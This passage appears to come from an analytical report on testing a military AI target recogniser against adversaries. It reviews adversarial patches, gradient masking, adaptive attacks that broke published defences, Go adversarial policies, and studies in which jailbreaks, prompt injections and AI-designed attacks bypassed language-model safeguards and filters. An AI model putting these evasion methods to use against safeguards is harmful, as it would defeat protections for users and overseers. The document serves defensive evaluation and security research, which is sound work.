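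Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, under which the attacker receives an ordinary image at random and may change it only slightly. They could not find a compelling real case in which an attacker had to work under such a restriction. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and they describe their own attack scenarios as sketches. They also accept that researchers may have good reasons unrelated to security for studying small changes, but those reasons don't apply to a programme office deciding whether to field a weapon.

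An enemy can get past each kind of limit in the recogniser's case and still obey the 5% patch rule.

*Size and place.* The rule applies only to the printed patch, so it doesn't limit netting, branches, mud or an odd parking angle, which can change far more of the picture. A printed sheet on the ground beside the vehicle covers none of the vehicle.

All 500 images were used to test whether a patch could hide a vehicle. An enemy may instead want false marks, and could put a small patch on a lorry or a plywood decoy to try to cause them. The adversarial leg provides no evidence about such attacks, which could waste weapons or lead to a strike on a civilian vehicle.

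*Sensor band.* The test images recorded only visible light. If the aircraft's camera also responds to near-infrared light, two materials that looked alike in the tests may look different in flight. A later upgrade can also allow attacks outside the assumed bound. If the programme adds a thermal camera for night flights, the 500 images will be no evidence about how the recogniser handles hidden or false sources of heat.

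The recogniser's bound on the enemy's knowledge includes a full copy of the network. A cautious reviewer might ask the programme office to narrow the claim to enemies who do not have the network. The narrower claim would no longer cover an enemy who recovered the network from even one aircraft that came down in its territory with its computer intact.

The enemy can make more tries than the testers, who stopped at 500 images. Every enemy vehicle that the aircraft flies over is another try, and the ones that escape attack show the enemy what works. If each try has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the enemy has a 39% chance of at least one success in 500 tries and a 99% chance in 5,000.

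*Physical access.* The patch rule assumes that the enemy can alter only its own vehicles. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter in a study for the US Air Force, treats cyber access to the data, model or software as the most likely way to corrupt an AI component. An enemy who gains access to the ground station can change what the operator sees without printing a patch.

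All of these limits weaken over time because the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker moves first, because the defender can train on the attacker's examples. When a network is fielded, the programme office instead commits to one version, and the enemy has as long as that version stays in service to find a way around it.

### How far hardening carries over

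A developer might reply that hardening a network against patches makes it better at recognising vehicles in general, so it should also resist other attacks. Researchers have tested this by hardening models against one kind of change and attacking them with another.

The simplest way for an attacker to exceed the assumed bound is to make a larger change of the same kind. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a classifier of small photographs against attacks that could shift each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by up to 2. It classified 79% of images correctly under attacks of that size, but 29% when the limit rose to 8. A model without this training scored 0% at 8, so some protection carried over to the larger attacks.

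Changing the kind of attack can do more damage. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a model to resist small shifts to every pixel and measured 71% accuracy under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between those shifts and larger changes to fewer pixels, and to 9% when the alternative was to rotate or slide the image slightly.

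Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, showed that a developer who tests only against the attack used in training can choose a model that is weaker against other attacks. They trained 48 models and attacked them in eight ways, including with simulated fog and snow. Their score compares a model's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack, and 100 means the two are equal. As training against small pixel shifts grew stronger, the score on that attack rose from 7 to 88. The mean score on six other attacks rose from 14 to 42 and then fell to 32. A developer who looked only at the trained attack would have preferred the model that scored 88 on it and 32 on the others to one that scored 72 and 42.

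The experiment closest to the recogniser is in *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which tests the detection of people. It measures average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding every person and penalises false detections. Li, Zhu and colleagues trained one detector on adversarial patches alone, then attacked it with patches from another source and with two kinds of clothing whose printed patterns cover most of the body. One of the patterns looks like ordinary camouflage. The detector scored 35 against the patches, 0.8 against the camouflage and 1.6 against the other clothing. A detector without adversarial training scored 37 against the patches, so training on patches alone did not help even against other patches.

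| Study | Hardened against | Result on that attack | Result outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Liu | Pixel shifts up to 2 | 79% accuracy | 29% (shifts up to 8) |
| Tramèr and Boneh | Small pixel shifts | 71% accuracy | 16% (or concentrated changes), 9% (or rotation and sliding) |
| Kang and colleagues | Strong pixel shifts | Score of 88 | Mean score of 32 (six other attacks) |
| Li and colleagues | Patches | Average precision of 35 | 1.6 and 0.8 (adversarial clothing) |

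Li and colleagues then widened the training by adding faint noise over the whole image and concentrating the patches where the detector was most sensitive. Average precision rose to 78 against patches, about 60 against the first clothing pattern and 56 against the camouflage, although the training included no clothing. Hardening can therefore protect against attacks that the developer never used in training, but how well it does so depends on the network. A detector with a different design, trained the same way, scored 57 against the camouflage but only 17 against the first clothing pattern. Most of these scores come from digital images, and the study's physical evidence was four videos.

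*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports similar variation among defences that locate a patch and remove it or reduce its effect. One such defence scored 4 against a patch type missing from its training data, and 71 after retraining on a wider collection of patches that still excluded that type. The same retraining raised another defence's score only from 18 to 22. Knowing how much the retraining helped one defence would not have let someone predict the result for the other.

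*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compared a spam filter hardened only against inserted extra characters with one hardened against the full set of attacks. The first filter trailed the second by at most 2.3 percentage points on five similar tricks it had not been hardened against, but by 19.8 points on look-alike letters, which change how the computer encodes the text. Resistance seems to carry over well within a family of attacks and poorly between families. For vehicles, there is no settled list of these families. A patch and a camouflage net may seem similar to a tester but affect a network quite differently.

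Tramèr and Boneh also proved, for a simplified problem, that resistance to one attack can rule out resistance to another. In this problem, the classifier has one strong clue and many weak ones. An attacker can fool a classifier that relies on the strong clue with one large change, and one that adds up the weak clues by changing all of them slightly. No classifier for this problem can average less than 50% error across the two attacks, which is no better than guessing. The trade-off was smaller on photographs. Training on both attacks raised a classifier's accuracy from 16% to 61% against an attacker who could choose either one, compared with a ceiling of about 66% if there had been no trade-off.

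Combinations of attacks are harder to cover. One of their models, trained on both pixel shifts and rotations, scored 66% against an attacker who chose one or the other, but 56% against an attacker who combined weaker versions of both. As with the patched vehicle in fog, a recogniser that handles patches and odd parking angles separately may still miss the two together. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tests patches both alone and combined with image noise for much the same reason.

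Some evidence is more hopeful. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports 7,200 measurements on image classifiers built from pretrained networks. Researchers hardened each model against one kind of small pixel change, then tested it on clean images, three kinds of deliberate change, and ordinary corruptions such as blur and snow. Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical rankings). On two of the six image collections, the best models classified more than 80% of images correctly under every condition.

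But rankings can correlate even when the scores are low, and the best configuration overall averaged about 66% accuracy across all collections and conditions. The correlation was also weaker for small networks (0.61, compared with 0.85 for large ones), and an uncrewed aircraft may have room only for a small network. None of the tests used patches, clothing or netting. The results support some confidence about mild changes that resemble the training attack, which is less than the programme office needs.

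### The Marines and the cardboard box

A story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, shows how far outside the assumed adversary bound people can go without technical skill. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, was developing a system to detect approaching people. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around it while engineers improved the algorithm. On the seventh day, the engineers put the detector in the middle of a traffic circle and asked eight Marines to reach it from about 300 metres away without being detected.

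All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and another stripped branches from a fir tree and walked up disguised as one. The engineers' data showed people walking, and none of these Marines looked much like that.

This evidence is thin. Scharre got the story from Phil Root, a DARPA official, and it includes no detection rates, test plan or description of the network. Eight successes in eight independent trials would show, at 95% confidence, only that this kind of evasion works at least 69% of the time, and these trials were not independent because some Marines worked in pairs. The detector is also several years old, and a current one might detect a person whose feet show under a box. The story is still good evidence that such attacks exist, because one success is enough to show that.

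The cardboard box also shows the weakness of a narrow adversary bound. If the engineers had spent the week printing patches for the Marines' uniforms and found that the detector resisted all of them, the box would have worked just as well.

### Excalibur in Ukraine

Excalibur is a 155 mm artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a target. It contains no AI in the sense used here, but it is a tested weapon whose enemy adapted to it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that the shells had an efficiency rate of 70% when Ukraine first used them and 6% six weeks later, as Russian electronic warfare units adjusted. If efficiency means the share of shells that hit, Ukrainian gunners went from needing about 1.4 shells per hit to about 17.

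The Washington Post reported in May 2024, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, that the hit rate fell below 10% over months and that Ukraine stopped using the shells in 2023. The two accounts agree on the size of the fall but not its speed. They may share some Ukrainian data, so they do not count as two independent measurements. Neither lets a reader separate the effect of jamming from other causes, such as worn gun barrels or wrong target coordinates. The evidence that the hit rate fell is much stronger than the evidence for the exact figures, because other GPS-guided weapons in Ukraine also had trouble with jamming.

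According to GAO's weapon assessments from the 2000s, the first version of the shell had to meet its accuracy requirement without jamming, and the next version had to meet it in a jammed environment as well. The adversary bound therefore included jamming, at least in name, but the phrase "a jammed environment" leaves out the limits of the protection. Those limits depend on how many jammers the testers used, how powerful they were, how close they were to the target, and whether they only drowned out the GPS signal or also sent false ones.

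DOT&E's reports on the shell would probably have those details, but the office has taken its public reports off its website, as Terrill described. It is therefore unclear whether Russian jamming was stronger than anything in the tests, which would put it outside the bound, or whether the tests missed a weakness at levels they were said to cover. In either case, the early 70% figure was accurate for an enemy who had not yet responded, but it stopped being a useful forecast within weeks or months.

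### Widening the bound

The obvious remedy, hardening and testing the recogniser against more attacks, often makes it less accurate on ordinary images. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the strongest training against pixel shifts lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87% to 71%. In Hou and Liu's experiment, training against shifts of up to 8 lowered it from 95% to 84%. The recogniser must fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary scenes, so losing even one percentage point of accuracy would add 10 failures per 1,000, ten times the limit.

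The loss is not always large. Li and colleagues' widened training lowered their main person detector's average precision by less than one point on one set of clean images and raised it on another. But simply training on bigger patches can make the detector less robust. When they doubled the width of the training patch, the score fell from 78 to 63 against patches and from 51 to 25 against one of the clothing patterns.

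Hou and Liu offer a way to reduce the trade-off with a network that takes the expected strength of the attack as an input and adjusts itself. On small photographs, one such network scored 94% on unaltered images and 45% against shifts of up to 8, about as good as separate models trained for each level, but it still failed more than half the time against those shifts. Someone also has to estimate how strong the enemy's attack will be, although Hou and Liu report that the network copes when the estimate is wrong.

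Mathematical guarantees need the narrowest bounds. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within stated assumptions can succeed. One of them requires the user to fix the number and size of the patches in advance, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. The programme office can widen its bound, but the bound can include only kinds of change that someone has thought of.

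### Testing past the bound

Testers can also exceed the bound on purpose to see how the system fails. A US Department of Defense rule, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), already takes a similar approach. It took effect on the same day as its companion AI testing manual and calls for testers to find the thresholds at which a system can still operate "at a stated likelihood of success".

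Testers could enlarge the patch on the vehicle in steps, from 5% of its area to 40%, and then add netting in stages. Suppose the recogniser finds every vehicle with a 5% patch and 97% of them with a 10% patch, but only 20% of them with a 15% patch. A commander would learn that performance drops sharply just beyond the approved limit, which testing only at 5% would not show. If performance fell gradually instead, a small error in the bound would matter much less.

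Each step requires new attacks, printing and flights, and the results still cover only the attacks that the testers managed to build. This kind of testing also works only for attacks that vary along a scale, such as patch size, so it would not have found the cardboard box.

At little cost, the programme office could add a day like the Marines' seventh, in which soldiers who know vehicles, but not necessarily machine learning, try to get past the recogniser with whatever they find. This would not produce a failure rate, but it could show the office which kinds of change its bound had left out while there was still time to test them properly.

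### Limits of use

If the programme cannot widen the bound, it can tell users which conditions the evidence covers. A statement might read: "Evidence supports use in daylight, against vehicles without netting or other cover, where the enemy uses no more than small printed patches." Such a statement is easy to write but may severely limit the system's use, since it could exclude most of a real battlefield.

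It also works better for some limits than for others. A pilot can tell whether it is night, but if the recogniser fails to mark a netted tank, the operator would have to find the tank by some other means to learn that the recogniser was outside its limits, and would then not need the recogniser. Software that warns of unfamiliar inputs might help, but according to the National Academies chapter, AI models cannot reliably recognise data from outside their training conditions.

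A stated limit mainly helps before a mission. Commanders who know the enemy has begun to use netting can decide not to rely on the recogniser for that mission.

### Triggers for retesting

The last common remedy is to reopen the assurance case when the enemy changes. Under the companion manual, programmes are to say how they will re-evaluate a system after fielding, as the system and the threats evolve. Testers are to use the latest intelligence and account for new ways of attacking when they update their risk assessments. But the manual's list of activities that programmes must repeat for acquisition decisions weakens this remedy. The list marks the risk assessment and regression tests "Yes" but adversarial test events "Pathway Dependent", so whether a programme repeats the adversarial tests depends on how it is buying the system.

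Every retrained network is a new system and needs retesting, since the 4,603 clean scenes support a claim only about the old one. If the enemy adapts every six weeks, as Patt's figures suggest for Excalibur, and the developer retrains each time, the programme would need about 40,000 fresh failure-free scenes a year. Work such as *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) looks for better ways to update a model as new attacks appear, but a more efficient update still produces an untested network.

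A trigger also needs a detectable failure to set it off. Ukrainian gunners could see that their shells were missing, but when a recogniser overlooks a tank, the screen looks the same as if no tank were there. To notice that the recogniser was missing more tanks, the programme would need a separate check, such as regular comparison with ground reports or another sensor. Until that check detected the change, crews would be relying on evidence about methods the enemy no longer used.

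## Adversarial evidence limited to known attack methods

An enemy may be able to fool the recogniser while staying within the adversary bound. Suppose a printed patch covering 5% of a vehicle hides it from the recogniser, but none of the testers' five methods would ever produce that patch. The results on the 500 images would look just as good, but the claim that no permitted patch fools the recogniser would be false.

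### What a failed search is worth

A clean result is reassuring only if the search would probably have found a weakness had there been one. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how reassuring. Let *w* be the probability, before the search, that a successful attack exists inside the bound, and let *f* be the chance that the testers find one if it exists. The search comes out clean if there is a weakness and the testers miss it, which has probability *w*(1 − *f*), or if there is no weakness, which has probability 1 − *w*. The doubt that remains after a clean search is therefore

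*w*(1 − *f*) / (*w*(1 − *f*) + 1 − *w*).

Suppose an assessor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a weakness exists. If the search would find it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. If the search would find it 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 0.35 / 0.85, or 41%.

| Chance that the search finds an existing weakness | Doubt after a clean search, starting from 50% | Doubt after a clean search, starting from 90% |
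|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 8% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 60% | 29% | 78% |
| 30% | 41% | 86% |

The formula does not include the number of images, because a method that cannot produce a certain kind of patch will fail on the 500th image for the same reason as on the first.

Adding attack methods helps if they differ. Five methods that each had an independent 30% chance of finding the weakness would together find it 83% of the time, and a clean result would leave a 14% chance that the weakness exists. If all five are variants of one algorithm, they will tend to miss the same weaknesses, and that chance will stay near 41%.

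Nobody can determine *f* from a test report. But researchers have retested published defences with better attacks, and their results show how often the original searches missed a successful attack. They mostly used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

### Detectors that looked for the wrong thing

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network get them wrong. They tried a strong general-purpose attack by someone unaware of the detector, an adaptive attack by someone who knew everything about it, and an attack by someone who knew how it was trained but had no copy of it.

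Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their developers had reported, even against the unaware attacker. The adaptive attacks defeated all ten. Five detectors gave no extra protection against them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One of these detectors was a network trained to put altered images into a separate category. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it, it caught almost every image of a handwritten digit that two older attack methods had altered. It also caught 98.5% of the images altered by their own stronger attack when that attack wasn't designed to evade the detector. When they designed the attack to fool the detector too, it succeeded every time, with only about 10% more alteration to the images on average. The detector had learned to spot traces of particular attack programs, and an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid leaving them.

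### Gradient masking

Most automated attacks on image networks work like the patch attack on the recogniser. The attack program computes how each pixel affects the network's score, and these effects together make up the gradient. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to the attack program without removing the weakness.

If the recogniser's developer rounds the "enemy vehicle" score to the nearest whole percent, a tiny change to one pixel will usually leave the rounded score unchanged. The computed effect of every pixel is then zero, so the attack program has no direction to move in and reports that it found no attack. Yet rounding hardly alters which vehicles the network marks, so a patch that hid a tank before the change would almost always still hide it, despite the much better test result.

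Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many published defences had this effect, often unintentionally. Some included a step, like the rounding, that has no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so the gradient changed direction on each run. Others passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

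"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed, without a mathematical proof, that their defence resisted attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks beat six of the seven completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits each developer had set. One defence's reported accuracy under attack fell from 46% to 9%. The accuracy of another, which randomly resized and padded each image, fell from 33% to 0%. Its developers had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

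A third defence re-encoded every colour value as a string of ones and zeros. Combined with hardening, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under direct attack, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 30%. Ordinary hardening alone kept about 50%, so the re-encoding had made the network weaker. The developers' own results showed that their direct attack was not working properly. Images they had built to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67%, a larger drop than the direct attack caused. An attacker with full access can do everything that one without access can, so the direct attack should have done at least as much damage.

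Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of the other two defences, both forms of hardening, below what their developers had claimed. But the better of the two still got more than half of the attacked images wrong, and the developers of the other had claimed only 16% accuracy. Both fall far short of the claim made for the recogniser, which is that no permitted patch works.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

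- Attacks that take a single step do better than attacks that take many.
- Attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no size limit sometimes fail.
- Random guessing finds successes where the gradient finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not help the attacker.

Testers could easily check the recogniser for the third sign by letting the patch cover the whole vehicle. If their program still cannot hide the vehicle, the fault is almost certainly in the program, and its 500 failures at 5% are very weak evidence that the recogniser is robust.

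### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Developers responded to these results by trying adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, most of them already put through such tests, and found every one much less robust than its published results had indicated.

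| Defence | Developers' result under attack | Later result | Why the original test missed the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a deliberately jagged response, plus hardening | 50% accuracy | 0.2% | Few steps, and no direct attack that works without the gradient |
| Group of networks whose answers form a code | 57% accuracy | under 5% | An unstable calculation masked the gradient |
| Group of networks trained to differ from each other | 48% accuracy | 0% | The attacks stopped too early |
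| Statistical detector | 71% of attacks detected | 0% detected | The test images were unusually confident or unusually borderline, and so easy to spot |
| Random deletion and repair of pixels, plus hardening | 50% accuracy | 32% | The attack did not average over the randomness |
| Hardened detectors, one per category | 30% accuracy | 11% | The attack wasted effort on detectors that did not matter |

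The third row shows how much a result can depend on the effort put into the search. The developers had run several attacks for only ten steps each. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same networks under the same limit on changes to the images. Larger steps cut the accuracy from 48% to 26%, and more steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times on each image gave 7%, a different kind of attack gave 5%, and a few more repeats gave 0%. An evaluator could have stopped at any of these points and reported that figure as the network's accuracy under attack.

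The developers of that defence had also tested it against many attacks, but three of them were nearly the same algorithm, so if one failed, the others probably would too. The recogniser's assurance case counts five methods without explaining how they differ.

Tramèr and colleagues thought the developers of the hardened detectors "seemed to have done everything right", and at first expected the defence to survive. The flaw was in the quantity that the adaptive attack tried to maximise. This is especially worrying for a reviewer, who would have had to work through the formula to see it. In another case, the developers wrote their own version of a standard attack and left out a step, which made it much weaker.

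These results are strong because developers of twelve of the thirteen defences checked the new evaluations and agreed that they were accurate. But Tramèr and colleagues said that some versions of the techniques might still improve robustness, and a few of the thirteen defences kept part of their advantage.

### Language-model defences

The same problem recurred when researchers turned to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, so that it acts against its user. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

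Some defences only add wording to the model's instructions. Two of these let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of known attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. Others train the model on examples of attacks. One of those had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% under adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack on another succeeded every time. Four defences were separate filters that screen the model's inputs or outputs. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. The last two defences relied on a check that was meant to be hidden from the attacker, and both failed.

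The original tests had mostly reused lists of old attacks, or had run general-purpose attack programs with little computing power and without adapting them to the defence. The recogniser's testers worked in a similar way, using five known methods. Nasr and colleagues also warn that training on a fixed set of attacks is not enough to harden a network. The approach that has given real robustness creates new attacks against the current network throughout training.

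Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 69% for an automated search.

Across the four studies, attackers beat the published claims for 42 of 44 defences: all ten in 2017, seven of nine in 2018, all thirteen in 2020 and all twelve in 2025. The developers had already tested these defences themselves, so 95% is a rough estimate of the probability that a claim is wrong even after the developer's tests support it. A failed search for attacks can only lower that probability, so it must have been at least as high before the tests. Even odds are therefore a generous starting point for an unproved defence.

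The estimate is rough. These were academic defences, and a weapons programme may test more carefully. Most of the claims were about accuracy under attack, which is easier to meet than a claim that no attack succeeds. The researchers also chose what to attack, although they don't seem to have looked for easy targets. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers that proposed detectors, and Athalye and colleagues took every defence of a certain type from one conference.

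### Go programs that lost to weak players

In the board game Go, an attacker cannot exceed the bound, because the rules fix which moves are legal. If a program loses to a strange but legal strategy, its developers' search missed a strategy inside the bound.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its internal values. Their first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by tricking it into ending the game too early. The training took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

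Wang and colleagues then added a rule to stop KataGo from making that mistake, and repeated the search. The new opponent used a different trick, luring KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without look-ahead, and 95.7% of games when KataGo looked far enough ahead to play much better than any human. Amateurs could beat this opponent. Someone who had retested the patched program only against the first trick would have seen the trick fail and approved the patch.

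KataGo's developer responded by adding ring-shaped positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that a hardened version never lost to the original opponent. They then trained that opponent further against the hardened version, using 8% of the computing that had gone into the defence, and its win rate rose to 92%. Another opponent used a tactic unrelated to rings and won 91% of games against KataGo playing with a moderate amount of look-ahead.

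Tseng and colleagues tried to strengthen a program by alternating attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program usually beat all the opponents from earlier rounds. But a new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program, won 81% of games against it when the program used a moderate amount of look-ahead. Switching to a different network design didn't solve the problem either, as that program lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

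The defences had some value. With eight times more look-ahead, the nine-round program lost only 4% of games to the same new opponent, although another opponent won 42% of games when the program looked much further ahead still. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence in their nine rounds. A military programme that spends most of its money on hardening and a little on attack testing has that ratio backwards.

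Go differs from target recognition, but the differences give KataGo advantages that a target recogniser lacks. KataGo plays far better than any human, its opponent has a short list of legal moves, and everybody knows the rules.

### AI agents that devise attacks

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks and that a person had to design each one. That has begun to change. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences without help. By 2026, AI agents were producing better attacks than people had published.

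In *Claudini* (2026), agents given more than 30 existing attack algorithms and a fixed computing budget developed new algorithms without human help. On one safeguard model, the new algorithms succeeded up to 80% of the time on harmful requests that the agents had not worked on, while the existing ones reached 50% at most. A developer who had tested that model with every published algorithm could easily have taken 50% for the worst case. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) reports a similar gain for attacks on AI agents. With one attack per test case, the attacks that its AI researchers found succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best competing search.

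Agents can also repeat the work whenever the defence changes. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated attacker that reruns its search against whatever defence is in place, so it can search again after a detector is trained on its last set of attacks. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) follows eight generations of attack and defence on a simulated car and a simulated walking robot. New attacks beat earlier defences, revised defences partly recovered, and a few attacks kept working throughout. There was only one run for each machine, so the results show that this can happen but not how often.

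Agents save the programme office much of the time it takes to design attacks for an adaptive test, but not the time it takes to fly them. Suppose that a specialist needs three weeks to design a new kind of patch, and that printing and flying it takes another week. In 16 weeks the testers can try four kinds. If agents cut the design time to almost nothing, the testers can try 16 kinds, and the number of flights becomes the limit. They can screen many more designs on a computer first, although that makes the test depend more on the simulator.

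The enemy can buy or build the same agents. A search that was thorough when the testers ran it may look weak a year later, even if the recogniser, the bound and the enemy's vehicles have not changed. The assurance case should therefore give the date of the search and the tools the testers used, so that a later reviewer can judge whether it is still strong evidence.

### When a list of techniques becomes a ceiling

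Requirements often name techniques because both sides of a contract need something they can check. For instance, the Department of Defense's manual on AI testing lists four counter-AI techniques that live fire testing must include. The list is meant as a minimum.

In practice, developers and testers can easily end up doing no more than the list requires. If the recogniser's contract names the five patch methods, the developer hardens the network against those five because its payment depends on them, and the testers plan and budget for the same five. Once the network withstands them all, the requirement is met, and a tester who wants to try a sixth has to ask for money and time for work that nobody is required to do.

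Hardening also makes the search less informative. The five methods might originally have had a good chance of finding a weakness, but hardening removes mainly the weaknesses that those methods can find. If there is a 50% chance that some other weakness remains, and the five methods have only a 5% chance of finding it, a clean result lowers the chance that it remains only to 49%. The result confirms that the hardening worked against the listed methods but gives little evidence about other weaknesses. Reusing the actual attack images makes this worse, as the next section explains.

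Even with no contract involved, researchers have treated a checklist as sufficient. The five warning signs of masked gradients were meant to help people notice problems, and Athalye and colleagues said that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a trend of assuming that a defence with none of the signs did not mask gradients. They argue that the signs do not describe every case of masking, so their absence cannot rule it out. Tramèr and colleagues gave a general reason to expect this problem with any list, which is that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

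A better requirement would keep the list of techniques, because without one some programmes would test almost nothing, and add a second, open-ended stage. After the developer has frozen the network, a team that has seen how it works would get a fixed number of weeks to beat it by any method within the bound. The contract can specify the weeks, the people and the access, all of which an inspector can check as easily as a list of techniques.

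### Buying a better search

A reviewer can better interpret "we found no attack" when the search budget is stated, including who searched, for how long, with what access and computing power, how many designs they tried and why they stopped. The recogniser's case includes the number of images and methods but none of these details.

The result of an adversarial test depends heavily on when the test stops. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) presents 21 scenarios in which an AI attacker sees how the defending model responds and changes its approach over several rounds. The attacker's success rate was between 0% and 1% when only its first turn was counted. A test that ended there would have made the defence look nearly perfect, whatever the attacker could do later.

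Testing against attackers with an artificially small computing budget is no better. Athalye and colleagues argue that making each attack take ten seconds to compute instead of one does not strengthen a defence. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about defences that a cluster of ordinary processors can beat in a day. Cryptography, by contrast, relies on computations that no available technology can perform.

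Even when every attack fails, testers can show whether more effort would have helped by recording the lowest "enemy vehicle" score that each search reached. If a hundred steps lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.80 and a thousand steps lowered it to 0.60, with the threshold at 0.50, the search was still making progress when it stopped. If the score levelled off at 0.95 under several very different methods, the clean result deserves more weight. Masked gradients can also make the score level off, so this check works only alongside the one with the whole-vehicle patch.

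The programme could also estimate *f* by planting weaknesses. Engineers would train ten copies of the recogniser, each with a different hidden flaw, such as ignoring any vehicle with a certain pattern on it, and ask the testers to find them. Finding nine of the ten would suggest that *f* is about 90%. But with so few copies, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. If the odds of a weakness were even before the search, the probability that one remained after a clean search could be as high as 31%. The planted flaws may also be easier to find than unintended ones, because an engineer thought of them.

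Outside teams lack the developer's reasons to stop searching for attacks once the result looks good. The thirteen defences from 2020 show that even developers who try to attack their own work can miss a great deal. Outsiders know less about the system, so Nasr and colleagues recommend giving them full details of the defence. A military programme cannot show a classified network to 500 strangers, and the team it can clear will be much smaller. Contest results from language models may also not apply to images. Nasr and colleagues note that people often beat programs at attacking language models, whereas simple algorithms have done better than people at attacking image networks. The recogniser probably needs algorithms to search for patches and people to search for other attacks.

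A standard attack suite is a ready-made set of attacks that anyone can run. It is a good first stage of testing because it makes results comparable and catches careless mistakes, but a poor final stage because it does not adjust to the defence. AutoAttack, the best suite in 2020, covered four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. It only partly succeeded on two of those four, which the hand-designed attacks broke completely. Suites also need extra work to run on some kinds of defence, such as detectors.

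Mathematical certification would remove the need to search for attacks within stated limits by proving that none can succeed, but *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security.

Developers may also be able to limit what a successful attack can do. *AutoDojo* found that the defences that held up best restricted where the AI agent could get the inputs for its actions, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. A similar rule for the recogniser would be that a mark on the screen cannot lead to a strike until a separate sensor, which a printed patch does not affect, confirms it. This would guard against false marks but not against hidden vehicles, because the crew would have no mark to confirm.

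### What a real enemy would know

People who defend a fielded system often object that laboratory attackers have unrealistic advantages. The attackers have the full network, its training recipe and time to study both, while a real enemy might have only a few photographs of a crashed aircraft. On this view, a defence that a researcher can defeat could still be good enough in war.

This is partly true. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks built on a substitute network are often weak, and that the best typically succeed less than half the time. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, one language-model defence let through 76% of attacks from a search that used no explicit knowledge of the defence, and 95% from one that used full knowledge of how it worked. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines nine image defences to see whether defences that fail against fully informed attackers might still hold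 against attackers who adapt but have less access.

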